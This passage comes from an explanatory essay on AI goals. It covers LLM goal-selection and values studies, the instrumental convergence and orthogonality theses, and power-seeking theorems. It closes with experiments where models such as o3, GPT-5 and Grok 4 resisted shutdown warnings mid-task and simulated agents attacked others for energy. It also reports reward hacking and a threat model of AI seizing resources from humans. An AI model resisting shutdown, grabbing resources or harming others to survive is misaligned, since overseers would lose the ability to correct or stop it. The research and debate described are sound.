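| Correct on the surprise test, new potions | 15% | 9% | 4% | 6% | 10% | 4% |

Entropy measures how evenly a player spread their choices over the potions. If *p* is the share of rounds spent on a potion, the entropy is the sum of −*p* ln *p* over all six potions. It is 0 for a player who always chose the same potion, and ln 6, or about 1.79, for one who chose all six equally often. The human average of 1.67 is close to the entropy of a player who divided the rounds equally among five potions. An entropy of 0.12 means choosing the same potion nearly every time.

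People typically explored, worked out the recipes gradually and then rehearsed them in turn. GPT-5 and Qwen usually found one easy recipe and kept using it. GPT-5 chose a two-ingredient potion 93% of the time, compared with 61% for people. This gave it an excellent score in the free rounds, but it learned little else. Its median score on the test was 17%, which is what a player who knows one of the six recipes would get.

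Molinaro and colleagues see this as a sign of reward hacking, because the models exploited a known solution to keep getting positive feedback. A more charitable explanation is that the instructions described a game about making potions and didn't ask anyone to learn all the recipes, so a player who thought the point was to fill flasks would reasonably do what GPT-5 did. But the human players weren't rewarded for exploring either, and most of them explored anyway, perhaps because they were curious or bored with brewing the same potion.

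Claude's result is harder to interpret as a preference. In all 50 games, its favourite potion was the first one on the list, and it usually kept choosing that potion without finding the recipe. When Molinaro and colleagues replaced the potions with acrobatic moves but kept the game's structure, Claude's accuracy in the free rounds rose from 7% to 45%. The original score probably reflects trouble searching for recipes in the potion setting rather than a dislike of variety.

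Gemini 2.5 Pro was the main exception. Its preference for easy potions and its tendency to repeat a potion were close to those of people, both on average and in distribution. It also rehearsed the potions in cycles, as people did. But it spread its choices less evenly and learned far more than people did. Nearly every copy of Gemini learned all six recipes, while people ranged from learning few to learning all of them. The standard deviation of test scores was 3 percentage points for Gemini and 32 for people.

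A model that doesn't match the human average might still resemble a particular person, so Molinaro and colleagues looked for each player's nearest human. They expressed each measure of goal selection in units of the human standard deviation, so that measures with large numbers wouldn't dominate. They then calculated the distance from every game a model played to the most similar person, and from each person to the most similar other person. All five models, even Gemini with its human-like averages, were significantly further from their nearest human than people were from theirs. A model can be close to average on several individual measures but combine them in a way no person did.

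Several changes to the experiment made little difference. When Molinaro and colleagues asked three of the models to reason step by step, their accuracy improved, but GPT-5 still repeated its last choice 98% of the time. Telling the models to behave like university students earning course credit didn't reliably help either. Gemini's repetition rate fell to 33%, well below the human rate, and it cycled through the potions about five times as often as people did.

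Molinaro and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4, a newer model that can operate a computer, on a copy of the website people had used. It was correct in 27% of the free rounds, repeated its previous potion 84% of the time and scored 18% on known potions in the test. It differed significantly from people on every measure except the position of its favourite potion on the screen. Unlike GPT-5, it often repeated a recipe that had already failed. So the text format can't be the only reason for the differences, although models released since may play differently.

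In another game, players chose which sea animal to collect and could fill their net only by sticking with one kind. People tend to stay with their first choice for too long. Gemini and Qwen did so to a similar degree, GPT-5 did so even more, and Centaur switched too readily. Claude changed its choice in only ten of 40 games. Molinaro and colleagues warn that Gemini may have been trained on the human data, since that data was public.

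These games have an advantage over a survey because a model has to act on its choices, and those choices affect the rest of the game. But nothing serious is at stake, and an honest person and a fraudster could play the same way, so the games measure curiosity and persistence more than moral values. Some loss of variety is also unsurprising, because 50 games by one model are closer to one person playing 50 times than to 50 different people playing.

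### Values in ordinary conversations

Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, studied the values Claude expresses in real conversations. They took a random sample of 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the answer depended more on judgement than on fact. To protect users' privacy, they had Claude read the conversations and label the values in them. They counted as a value any consideration about what is good or right that seemed to have shaped Claude's reply. For example, if someone complained about a job and Claude suggested reshaping the role, the label might be "personal agency".

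The researchers found 3,307 different values in Claude's replies. The most common were helpfulness (23.4% of the conversations), professionalism (22.9%), transparency (17.4%), clarity (16.6%) and thoroughness (14.3%). The users' most common values were authenticity (3.8%), efficiency (2.6%) and clarity (2.2%).

These percentages look very different partly because Huang and colleagues counted both stated and implied values for Claude, but only stated values for users. As a result, they found an average of 4.0 values per conversation for Claude and 1.48 for users. It is fairer to compare shares of all the values found for each. Claude's top five values make up nearly 24% of its total, while the users' top five make up roughly 8% of theirs, assuming the average of 1.48 covers every conversation. Claude's values are more concentrated even by this measure, as one would expect of a single assistant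 talking to many people.

Claude also adapts to the person it is talking to. In conversations where it supported what the user wanted and the user had expressed a value, it expressed the same value 20.1% of the time. When it strongly resisted the user, which happened in 3.0% of conversations, that figure was 1.2%. Resistance mostly occurred when people wanted harmful or unethical content, and Claude then tended to respond to values such as deception by expressing honesty and harm prevention. Some of the likeness between Claude and its users therefore comes from Claude repeating the values they express. If Ana asks for help with an honest letter to her landlord and Claude stresses honesty, the method records the same value for both of them. Huang and colleagues leave open whether such mirroring is a suitable response or a form of flattery.

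All ten of Schwartz's values seem to have some counterpart among Claude's. Stimulation, for instance, corresponds to intellectual curiosity and playfulness. But more than half of the values Claude expressed were practical or about knowledge, such as logical coherence, and lists of human values rarely include those. Huang and colleagues suggest that AI systems may need their own value framework.

The setting may explain much of that conclusion, since people mostly talk to Claude to get something done. A researcher who read only Ana's handover notes from the ward would find clarity and thoroughness, but no sign that she cares about her sister. The same limitation applies to the users' values. "Authenticity" came up most often when people were writing marketing material, fiction or job applications, so it may describe the text they wanted more than how they want to live. Claude also did the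 labelling, and it may be inclined to see helpfulness in its own replies. Human reviewers found that its labels fitted the conversations 98.8% of the time, but a label can fit and still leave out something more important.

In 2026 Anthropic followed up this work by reducing the thousands of values to a few axes, based on which ones tend to appear together. Replies that are "warm", for example, are often also "encouraging" and "positive". The axes make it easier to compare Claude models with one another, or Claude's replies in different languages. Comparing Claude with people would still require something like a large sample of human assistants answering the same requests.

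### Which people are the standard?

Each of these comparisons uses a different group of humans. Molinaro's players were university students, and Huang's sample was people who used Claude during one week. Zhang's respondents are much more varied, but their global average hides large differences between countries. The group with uniformly low scores is most common in South Asia, Southeast Asia and parts of the Middle East, while the largest group is concentrated in English-speaking countries and East Asia. A change that brings a model closer to people in one region could therefore move it away from people in another. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they questioned the models mostly in English, which may have favoured answers typical of English-speaking cultures.

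If a paper reports only that a model is close to "human values", readers can't tell whose values it means. Most of the alignment papers that Smart and colleagues reviewed left this unclear.

Developers also don't usually try to make a model resemble the average person. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out the values Anthropic wants its model to have, which include being "exceptionally helpful while also being honest, thoughtful, and caring about the world". Few people are exceptionally helpful to every stranger who writes to them, so if the training worked, Claude should differ from the average respondent. We can't tell from a distance of 0.6 whether a model is kinder than most people or just odd. Some differences are certainly not ones the constitution calls for, such as the model's habit of choosing the first potion on the list.

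## Do all agents pursue survival and resources?

Tests of today's models can't show what a far more capable agent would want. Some writers on AI think we can still predict a few of its goals, because they would be useful to it whatever else it wanted. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro makes this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He calls a tendency a "drive" if an advanced AI will have it unless its designers explicitly counteract it. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a short conference talk, he gives the example of a robot that only wants to play chess. He predicts that unless its designers are very careful, it will break into other machines to copy itself, steal resources, and resist anyone who tries to unplug it.

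Bostrom develops the same idea in his instrumental convergence thesis, but he finds the word "drive" misleading. People file tax returns to stay out of trouble, and hardly anyone feels an urge to file them. An AI could likewise protect itself without anything like a fear of death.

### The argument step by step

Put together, the two versions come to roughly this:

1. An agent has a final goal that depends on the future, and it chooses the actions that it expects to serve that goal best.
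2. In many situations, the agent can do more for its goal later if it still exists. So it has a reason to survive.
3. It will do those things later only if it still has the goal. So it has a reason to keep its goal.
4. It will do them better if it reasons better and has better tools. So it has a reason to improve itself.
5. Almost any goal takes some space, time, matter or energy, and an agent with more of these can usually achieve more. So it has a reason to acquire resources.
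6. A sufficiently intelligent agent will recognise these reasons and act on them.
7. Therefore, intelligent agents with a wide range of final goals are likely to pursue survival, the preservation of their goals, self-improvement and resources.

The premises don't specify a final goal, so the conclusion is meant to apply to chess robots, paperclip makers and people. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) groups most of these instrumental goals under the heading of power, since an agent that is dead or has no resources can do little. But Bostrom claims only that his thesis holds for "a wide range" of goals and situations, and he describes many exceptions.

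Survival means something different for software than for Ana. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a later text on Omohundro's website, predicts that AI systems will spread copies of themselves across different places, so that losing one copy matters less. Each copy would usually still protect itself, because it is more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of the other copies' commitment. Bostrom thinks that for such software the survival of the goal matters more than the survival of any one copy. If two copies of the booking agent are looking for Ana's flight, deleting one hardly reduces her chance of getting to Lisbon. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes a related exception to self-protection, in which the weaker of two AIs with the same goal may give way to the stronger.

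Omohundro explains why an agent would protect its goal by imagining one that loves books and meets an arsonist who wants to make it love burning them. The agent's love of books gives it a strong reason to refuse. This reasoning applies only to final goals, since an intelligent agent will drop an instrumental goal as soon as it finds a better way to achieve its final ones. Omohundro and Bostrom also list cases where an agent might change even a final goal. It could delete a part of the goal that takes up a lot of storage and will probably never matter. It could adopt a real desire for revenge and let its enemies see it, to deter them from attacking. Or it could come to value keeping promises for its own sake, so that others would risk making deals with it.

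Omohundro expects almost every powerful system to improve itself, because a faster algorithm would help it from then on, and to treat any barrier to self-improvement as a problem to solve. He also expects it to remove its own inconsistencies, because an agent with circular preferences could keep paying to swap one option for the next without ever being better off. Bostrom is more cautious, because removing every inconsistency takes effort and may bring little benefit to an agent that nobody is trying to exploit. He adds that some agents may not need to be clever, such as one with good advisers or a sea squirt larva, which digests part of its own brain after attaching itself permanently to a rock.

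Bostrom argues that an AI without serious rivals could benefit from acquiring more resources almost indefinitely, whereas a person who has enough to live on might see little point in acquiring more. An AI that could build self-copying probes could collect material from other star systems by launching just one. Even if it cared only about its home planet, it could use that material to build better defences, or computers to plan with.

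He extends the point to an AI whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Suppose it has made them and is 99% sure that they all meet the specification. Another inspection, with any repairs that follow, would raise this to 99.9%, and the one after that to 99.99%. If success is worth 1 unit of utility, these inspections add 0.009 and 0.0009 units of expected utility. An agent that maximises expected utility and loses no utility by inspecting will never stop, and it may want more equipment to inspect with. But if each inspection reduces utility by 0.001 units, the agent will do the first and skip the second. So a modest goal doesn't guarantee modest behaviour, although a small loss of utility from each extra step can be enough to make the agent stop.

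*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a post by the research project Responsible Intelligent Systems, objects against Omohundro's chess robot that a chess program's goals mean nothing outside the space of moves it searches. This is true of ordinary chess engines, so premise 2 gives them no reason to protect a power cable. Omohundro's robot differs because it has a model of the world that includes itself, and a goal about what happens in that world. Omohundro notes that the kind of goal matters, since a robot that aimed to increase the number in its internal record of wins could change the number and never play again.

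### Could intelligence change an agent's final goals?

The orthogonality thesis concerns ends rather than means. In Bostrom's examples, a brilliant AI might want only to calculate the decimals of pi or to count the grains of sand on Boracay. The sand counter could still share some means with Ana, since both would want to stay in working order and have a use for electricity. But she couldn't infer from this that it cared about weddings, or about her. The orthogonality thesis gives reason to doubt that a very intelligent machine would be wise enough to want good things, while the instrumental convergence thesis gives reason to doubt that a machine with a harmless goal would leave people alone.

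The orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is possible. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, highlights the words "could be" in Bostrom's supposition that programmers could give an AI stable and overriding final goals. The thesis doesn't imply that every goal is equally likely, or that developers can easily produce the one they want.

Some philosophers doubt that high intelligence is compatible with every possible goal. *What might superintelligences value?*, a post on the Oxford University Press blog, traces the disagreement to David Hume and Immanuel Kant. On the Humean view, learning about the world can show you how to satisfy your desires, but reason can't tell you what to desire in the first place. On the Kantian view, some things are worth wanting and others aren't, so fully rational beings would come to agree on what to want.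 This is a loose summary of Kant, who thought that reason requires any agent to be moral, whatever the agent desires. Moral realists, who believe in moral facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion, may similarly hope that if cruelty really is wrong, a sufficiently intelligent machine would notice and stop being cruel.

Bostrom's reply depends on his definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any that will occur on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but the man could still plan very well, for example by booking all his dental appointments for Tuesdays. Bostrom adds that even if fully grasping a moral fact always motivates people to act on it, an AI might lack whatever is needed to grasp it fully and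 still be very good at getting what it wants.

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue in *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* that the usual case for AI catastrophe switches between two meanings of "intelligence". They say an AI would need general intelligence to escape human control, meaning the kind humans have, which includes the ability to reflect on one's goals. But they find orthogonality plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which takes goals as given.

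A defender can answer that planning ability is enough to make an AI dangerous. An AI doesn't have to question its goals to find a security flaw or mislead its operators. Reflecting on a goal also doesn't force anyone to give it up, and many chess players have wondered whether chess is a good use of a life and kept playing. Müller and Cannon's objection works only if general intelligence includes being motivated by one's conclusions as well as being able to reach them. The insecure-code experiment gives some reason to doubt that, since the model became hostile but remained competent. However, that model was far less capable than the systems the dispute is about.

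The Kantian view might not be reassuring even if it were true. The Oxford University Press post describes a scenario in which superintelligent machines discover and freely adopt some purpose in the universe to which humans don't matter. It also argues that an AI can be reliably friendly only if it understands first-hand what it is like to have goals that can fail. That would make it the kind of rational agent whose values converge, so an attempt to build a friendly machine might produce one whose reasoning led it to stop being friendly.

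### What the theorems prove

Omohundro and Bostrom argued for the convergence thesis informally. Later researchers tried to prove parts of it mathematically, and a small example shows the main idea behind the best-known result.

Suppose an agent can either let someone switch it off or stay on. Being switched off leads to one outcome, while staying on lets it choose among three others. If each of the four outcomes is given a value at random, using the same method for each and allowing no ties, each is equally likely to be the best. Three of them require staying on, so staying on is best three times in four. With ten outcomes available to an agent that stays on, the share rises to 10/11, or about 91%.

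Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a much more general version. They use Markov decision processes, which are models in which an agent moves between states and receives a reward that depends on the state it is in. They define the power of a state *s* as

Power(*s*) = ((1 − *γ*) / *γ*) × E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

where *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in the state now, and *V*\*(*s*) is the total reward that an agent can get from there if it always acts in the best way. The number *γ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and E means the average over the reward functions that the agent might have. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves only what the agent can still influence. In the example, if each value is a random number between 0 and 1, and the agent remains in the outcome it reaches, power is just the average value of the best outcome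 still available. This is 1/2 for an agent that is off and 3/4 for one that can choose among three outcomes.

The theorems compare sets of options. Suppose that renaming states can turn everything the agent could do after shutdown into part of what it could do after staying on. Staying on then gives it at least as much power for "most" reward functions, meaning that if you shuffle the rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many shuffles favour staying on as favour shutdown. A second theorem gives the same result for which action is optimal, provided the agent can't reach those states by another route. Turner and colleagues point out that many environments in which an agent can be shut down or destroyed have this structure. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's thesis, stresses that the result comes from the layout of the environment and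 doesn't assume that machines have human instincts.

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares proved results about when an agent will take resources. They divide the universe into regions and give the agent a utility function that adds up how good the final state of each region is. The agent can take actions in a region that produce more resources than they use, and it can spend those resources elsewhere. Suppose the agent can achieve at most 100 units of utility in the other regions without resources from the region where humans live, and 108 with them. If the agent doesn't care what happens in the human region, every optimal plan takes resources from it. This is still true if the agent cares a little, so that the best and worst states of the human region differ by 5 units, because the agent gains 8 units elsewhere. If they differ by 10, the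 theorem doesn't show whether an optimal plan takes the resources.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy universe made of bits. The agent can burn any 0 or 1 for a unit of energy, which permanently ruins that bit, or spend a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible and gives some regions more weight than others. If it gives the human region no weight, and there are enough 0s elsewhere for it to improve, it burns all the bits there, or all but one. If it gives the region some weight, it still leaves almost nothing there as it was, because it burns bits or sets them to 1. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that, either way, the people living there are unlikely to get what they want.

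That conclusion relies on an assumption that isn't in the theorems, namely that what humans want is independent of what the agent wants. If the residents also liked 1s, they might be delighted with an agent that cared about their region. The result about indifference is more secure. Benson-Tilsen and Soares estimate that each square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and that the plants and other living things on an average square metre contain about 100 million joules. A powerful agent that didn't care about the Earth would need some reason to leave this energy alone. Having more energy available elsewhere wouldn't give it a reason, because it could take both.

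Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge the limits of their model. Real agents can't calculate the best possible plan, so the theorems describe what such agents would do if they could. The model also treats the agent as separate from the universe it acts on, which makes self-preservation awkward to represent. And it covers only agents that maximise something. In the 1950s, Herbert Simon proposed agents that "satisfice", meaning they accept any plan that is good enough. Benson-Tilsen and Soares aren't sure that this would be safe, because one good enough plan might be to build a powerful maximiser.

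Turner's theorems also assume that the agent acts optimally, and what counts as an option depends on how someone maps the states. The 3-in-4 result in the small example further assumes that the values are unrelated to what the outcomes are like and that the agent loses nothing by staying on.

### Some reason, a tendency, or any cost

People who discuss instrumental convergence often move between three claims of very different strength.

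| Claim about shutdown | What would establish it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| An agent has some reason to avoid it | Being off would make its goal less likely to succeed | Whether other reasons outweigh this one |
| Agents tend to avoid it | Most of the goals that agents are likely to have favour staying on | What a particular agent will do |
| An agent will avoid it at any cost | Nothing else the agent cares about could outweigh staying on | Whether it would succeed |

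The philosopher David Thorstad makes a similar distinction. His main criticism is that the evidence supports the weaker claims, while the fear of catastrophe needs something close to the strongest. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he admits that money would help him with many of his goals, but says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. To support the fear, one would have to show that a wide range of intelligent agents would pursue power so far that they permanently disempowered humanity.

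The small example can be extended to show how much this matters. Let the four values again be random numbers between 0 and 1, and suppose that staying on has a cost *c*, perhaps because the agent would have to deceive someone and dislikes doing so. Staying on is then best with probability

*P* = 3/4 − *c* + *c*⁴/4

With no cost, this is 75%. It falls to about 50% if *c* is 0.25 and to about 27% if *c* is 0.5. The agent has more options if it stays on in each case, so it always has some reason to stay on, but how often it acts on that reason depends on what else it values.

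Thorstad also objects that the theorems don't account for the designers of AI. Developers don't choose an AI's values at random, so showing that most possible reward functions favour staying on doesn't show that developers will choose one of those. He gives the example of a person who could help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. If you shuffled the moral values of these four actions, most arrangements would rank another action above helping, but that is no reason to expect a fairly decent person to harm her.

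Thorstad illustrates the point about maps of states with an invented place called Dreamland. Suppose the developers replace the single "off" state with a large network of states in which the agent harmlessly counts sheep and from which it can never return. In the small example, if Dreamland has ten outcomes and staying in the world has three, staying is best only 3 times in 13, or about 23%. Under the theorem, retiring to Dreamland would now be best more often than staying. One can reply that a sensible agent would see that counting sheep in ten ways is hardly better than being off. Thorstad agrees, but then the result depends on how the agent evaluates the states, and we no longer learn much from counting them.

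Defenders of the argument can reasonably answer part of this by pointing out that, in the version by Joe Carlsmith that Thorstad discusses, only some misaligned systems need to seek power over humans. One dangerous agent among thousands of harmless ones could be enough, just as a bank has to worry about robbers even though most people would never rob it. But this version still requires evidence that developers will build and release power-seeking agents, and the convergence thesis doesn't provide it.

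Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that AI systems will be misaligned to some extent, but notes that an AI that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would also count as misaligned. The known examples of goals going wrong mostly come from simple systems, such as one that learned to collect keys when it should have been opening chests. He asked the language model GPT-4o what it would do if its only aim were to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said it would not, and gave good moral reasons.

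A model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about what an agent would do, because it is only a stated preference, and an agent can understand what people value without caring about it. Thorstad makes a stronger point when he says that critics of AI have to argue for such indifference and can't just assume it. Experiments in which models face a real threat of shutdown are more informative than the theorems or the conversation.

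### How much follows from having any goal at all?

Dmitri Gallow asks in *Instrumental Divergence* what we could predict about an agent if we knew only that it was rational and that its desires were random. According to Thorstad, Gallow finds a bias only towards keeping options open, keeping one's current desires and leaving less of the future to chance, with no general bias towards resources or self-improvement. An agent with random values is as likely to prefer an outcome in which it is poor as one in which it is rich, so wealth helps only when it lets the agent choose among more outcomes later. Gallow also doubts that disempowering humanity would keep options open, since it would leave an agent with fewer others to interact with.

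In practice, resources very often let an agent choose among more outcomes, and developers don't give AI systems random goals. Companies want agents that make money, win contracts and finish long projects, and extra computing power helps with all of these. So convergence may be stronger for the AI systems people build than for agents with random desires. But this reply gives up the claim that convergence follows from intelligence alone. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which builds on the convergence thesis, concedes to Gallow that knowing which way an agent is inclined, without knowing how strongly, identifies an incentive but doesn't predict what the agent will do.

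Nathaniel Sharadin's objection concerns the idea of a reason. Each step of the argument is a claim that something, such as survival, would promote the agent's goal. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, he asks what "promote" means. One theory is that an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved, and another is that it does so if it fits the goal in the right way. Sharadin argues that neither theory supports the frightening conclusions people draw from convergence.

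An example suggests why the first theory is harder to apply than it looks. Suppose the booking agent has a 95% chance of getting Ana a seat, and could raise this to 95.1% by taking over a hundred other computers. The takeover makes success more likely than doing nothing would, but less likely than phoning the airline would, if a call would raise the chance to 99%. Whether the takeover promotes the goal therefore depends on what you compare it with, and even when it does, the agent may have much better options. A defender can avoid part of the problem by talking about expected utility instead of reasons. An agent that maximises expected utility ranks all its options and takes the best one, so it doesn't need a theory of promotion. But then the defender has to show that seizing power would be the best option, which is a stronger claim than that it would help.

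### People as a test case

Humans are intelligent agents with a wide variety of goals, so if all such agents pursued survival and resources no matter what, people would too. Most people do try to stay alive, and Bostrom observes that they usually seek far more resources than their basic needs require. He attributes much of this to social motives, such as status and attracting a partner. But there are many exceptions.

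Some people give up their lives. A parent may run back into a burning house for a child, and prisoners have died on hunger strike for a cause. These people aren't being stupid or failing to plan. The parent's final goals include the child's survival, and saving the child may mean dying. Premise 2 is only that in many situations an agent can do more for its goal later, and this isn't one of them. An AI might be in such a situation fairly often, because its task may end. Once Ana is in Lisbon, a booking agent whose only goal was to get her there has little reason to survive, except to check that she arrived.

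Other people stop trying to earn more when they think they have enough. Ana would like another €200, but she turns down extra night shifts because she values sleep and time with her friends more. Bostrom would say that this depends on her circumstances. She would probably accept the money if it required no effort and harmed nobody, and an advanced AI might be able to gather resources while giving up very little. That is a fair reply for resources that nobody else wants. If people already use the resources, what the AI gives up by taking them depends on whether it cares about those people.

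People also welcome changes in their own values. Bostrom gives the example of someone who doesn't especially like children but decides to have one, expecting to love it for its own sake once it is born. He suggests that this person may already want to become someone who cares in that way, or may want the life of a parent and accept the change as part of it. Others take up a religion or go to therapy partly to become a different sort of person.

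Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler go further in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal isn't failing to take the means to any goal it has, because it no longer has that goal. If Ana stops wanting to go to her sister's wedding, it isn't irrational of her to stay at home. She might be wrong to have stopped caring about her sister, but that is a criticism of her ends, and the convergence thesis is about means.

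The natural reply is that some decisions come before the change. Suppose that on Monday Ana wants to go, and someone offers her a pill that will make her stop caring by Friday. The pill would cut her chance of going from 95% to 5%. She still has the goal on Monday, and taking the pill would serve it badly. An AI that ranks every plan by its present utility function would judge a proposal to retrain it the same way. The timing problem seems more serious for agents whose goals drift, or that revise their goals directly without first checking whether the change would serve the old ones. Human goals often change in these ways, and it is an open question which description fits future AI systems better.

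These human cases are evidence against the claim that agents pursue survival "at any cost", but they are consistent with the weaker claim that agents have some reason to survive. The parent in the burning house had a reason to stay alive, but it was outweighed. People are an imperfect sample of agents, though. Evolution gave them a desire to live for its own sake, which makes them look more attached to survival than the instrumental argument would predict. On the other hand, they tire easily, have many competing goals and can rarely get away with much, so they may look more moderate than a capable machine with one goal.

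### Why shared means can cause conflict

Suppose the convergence thesis is right about many agents, and humans and AI systems both want to survive and acquire resources. They would still want different outcomes, because each wants its own survival and wants the resources for itself. In a remark that Kant repeats, King Francis I of France is supposed to have said that he wanted the same thing as his rival, the Emperor Charles V, when each wanted Milan for himself.

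Agents are more likely to be allies when they share a final goal than when they only need the same resources. If Ana and her sister both want Ana at the wedding, it hardly matters which of them pays for the ticket, because the money serves the goal they share. But suppose a city can generate 100 megawatts, its hospitals and homes need 60, and a data centre full of AI agents could use 70. The city is then 30 megawatts short of what the people and the agents want. There would be less conflict if the agents ran on something that people had no use for.

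Scarcity doesn't always lead to conflict. Some critics of Omohundro argue that cooperation and trade are also useful for almost any goal, so intelligent agents will learn to behave ethically. Benson-Tilsen and Soares find that, in their model, this argument holds only while trading brings an agent more than it could get by force or other means. The data centre may buy its electricity while people control the power stations and can cut it off. If it became able to take the full 70 megawatts safely, its interest in resources would give it no reason to leave enough for the hospitals, and any restraint would have to come from something else the agents valued.

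## Do today's AI systems seek survival and resources?

Researchers can look for early signs that a model seeks survival or resources by telling it that someone is about to switch it off, or by giving it a job that needs more resources than it has, and counting how often it breaks the rules. Some models break them often. But a model that resists shutdown doesn't necessarily want to live, because at least four explanations fit the behaviour.

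An AI that resists being shut down may have survival as one of its final goals. It may instead want only to finish a task, which it can't do once it is off. It may be imitating its training text, including stories in which computers refuse to be unplugged. Or it may have received conflicting instructions and guessed wrong about which one mattered more. These explanations predict different behavior when the conditions change.

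| Explanation | If shutdown comes after the task is finished | If the instructions clearly put shutdown first |
|---|---|---|
| Survival is a final goal | Resistance continues | Resistance continues, unless obedience matters more to the model |
| Survival is a means to finish the task | Resistance stops | Resistance continues, unless obedience matters more to the model |
| The model imitates stories | Depends on how much the scene resembles such a story | Depends on how much the scene resembles such a story |
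| The instructions conflict | Resistance stops | Resistance stops |

More than one explanation may be right, since a model could learn from stories that survival helps with tasks and still be confused about its instructions.

### Agents that can starve

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put LLM agents in a simulated world modelled on Sugarscape, a 1990s program in which simple creatures compete for food. At each step, an agent uses 1 unit of energy if it stays still and 2 if it moves. An energy source supplies 50 units, and an agent that runs out of energy dies. Agents can also share energy, kill others to take theirs, or use 150 units to produce offspring. The prompt described these rules but didn't give the agents a goal.

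In the harshest test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no energy source. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83.3% of trials. Masumori and Ikegami call the results evidence of "genuine survival instincts".

The researchers don't say how many trials they ran, but their averages and standard deviations fit six per condition, so GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials. When the prompt also said that the agent was a player in a simulation game, it attacked in one of six. They suggest that the original attacks reflected a real instinct rather than game-playing. But with so few trials, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. If the difference is real, it could also be because the model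 acts out whatever scene the prompt describes. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked half the time with either prompt.

When energy was plentiful, GPT-4o-mini agents reproduced without being told to. Reproducing uses a lot of energy and doesn't keep the parent alive, so this looks more like a model role-playing an organism than like self-preservation. Models differed in how persistently they looked for resources. GPT-4.1-mini agents mostly stopped moving once they had plenty of energy and the population had reached its limit, while GPT-4o agents kept exploring.

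A second test did give the agents a task, fetching treasure from the north. When the route was safe, seven of the eight models always complied. When it crossed a poison zone that would soon kill them, compliance fell to 33% for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, but stayed at 100% for GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The refusals don't necessarily show a drive to survive, because an agent that dies on the way can't deliver any treasure. Gemini 2.5 Pro's full compliance also casts some doubt on the idea that its behavior in the first test came from a strong survival instinct.

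### Shutdown in the middle of a task

The best-known shutdown experiments come from Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an organisation that studies risks from AI. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes a version with thirteen models. Each model solved a series of maths problems, requesting them one at a time. Partway through, a message warned that the next request would shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

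Thorstad doesn't find this very surprising, since the researchers had told the models to complete a task and gave them no reason to think shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance. When the prompt told models to comply with shutdown requests, GPT-5 stopped resisting and o3 resisted only 2% of the time, but Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. Grok 4's rate was 67% when the prompt added that it should comply even if this interfered with its task, and fell to 2% only when the prompt put shutdown above "literally any other instruction".

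Confusion explains the results for GPT-5 and o3 well, but it explains Grok 4's 67% less well because the prompt by then specified which instruction took priority. Grok 4 may simply have given more weight to finishing the task. Thorstad points out that one of the thirteen models accounts for most of the problem, and that nothing in the experiment would have caused serious harm.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examines a similar set-up but uses a stricter measure, counting a model as compliant only if it accepts the shutdown immediately. In 1,000 runs of each version, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied 7% of the time under the original instructions and 84% when the user had told it in advance to allow a shutdown. It complied every time when the user said that shutdown took priority over everything else and explained how to comply, even when the team told it that it would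 be wiped and replaced by a newer model. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time with both of these clearer prompts, in 500 runs each.

In the most useful comparison, the original instructions stayed the same, but the shutdown request came after the model had submitted its answers. All three models then complied in every run. This is hard to explain if survival was a strong final goal, because an agent with that goal would still have reason to resist being switched off after finishing some maths problems. Gemini did not resist in any of a thousand runs, which suggests that its true rate of resistance in that situation is below about 0.3%.

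The team accepts that the models could still have a mild preference for survival. The models may also not have believed the threat. In a third of the runs where Gemini failed to comply with the original instructions, its written reasoning included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge. Gemini failed in fewer runs after an advance warning, and the same suspicion appeared in 89% of those failures.

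A critic in the discussion below the post objects that instrumental convergence predicts these results. On this view, the models worked out that shutdown would stop them from finishing, then gave explicit instructions more weight than that reasoning. One of the investigators replies that avoiding shutdown because it would prevent one particular task differs from seeking to survive whenever there is a choice, and that only the first is needed to explain the data. The critic answers that instrumental convergence never required more than the first, since the same reasoning applies to task after task. The two largely agree about what happened, but the critic expects longer training to strengthen this reasoning until clear instructions no longer outweigh it.

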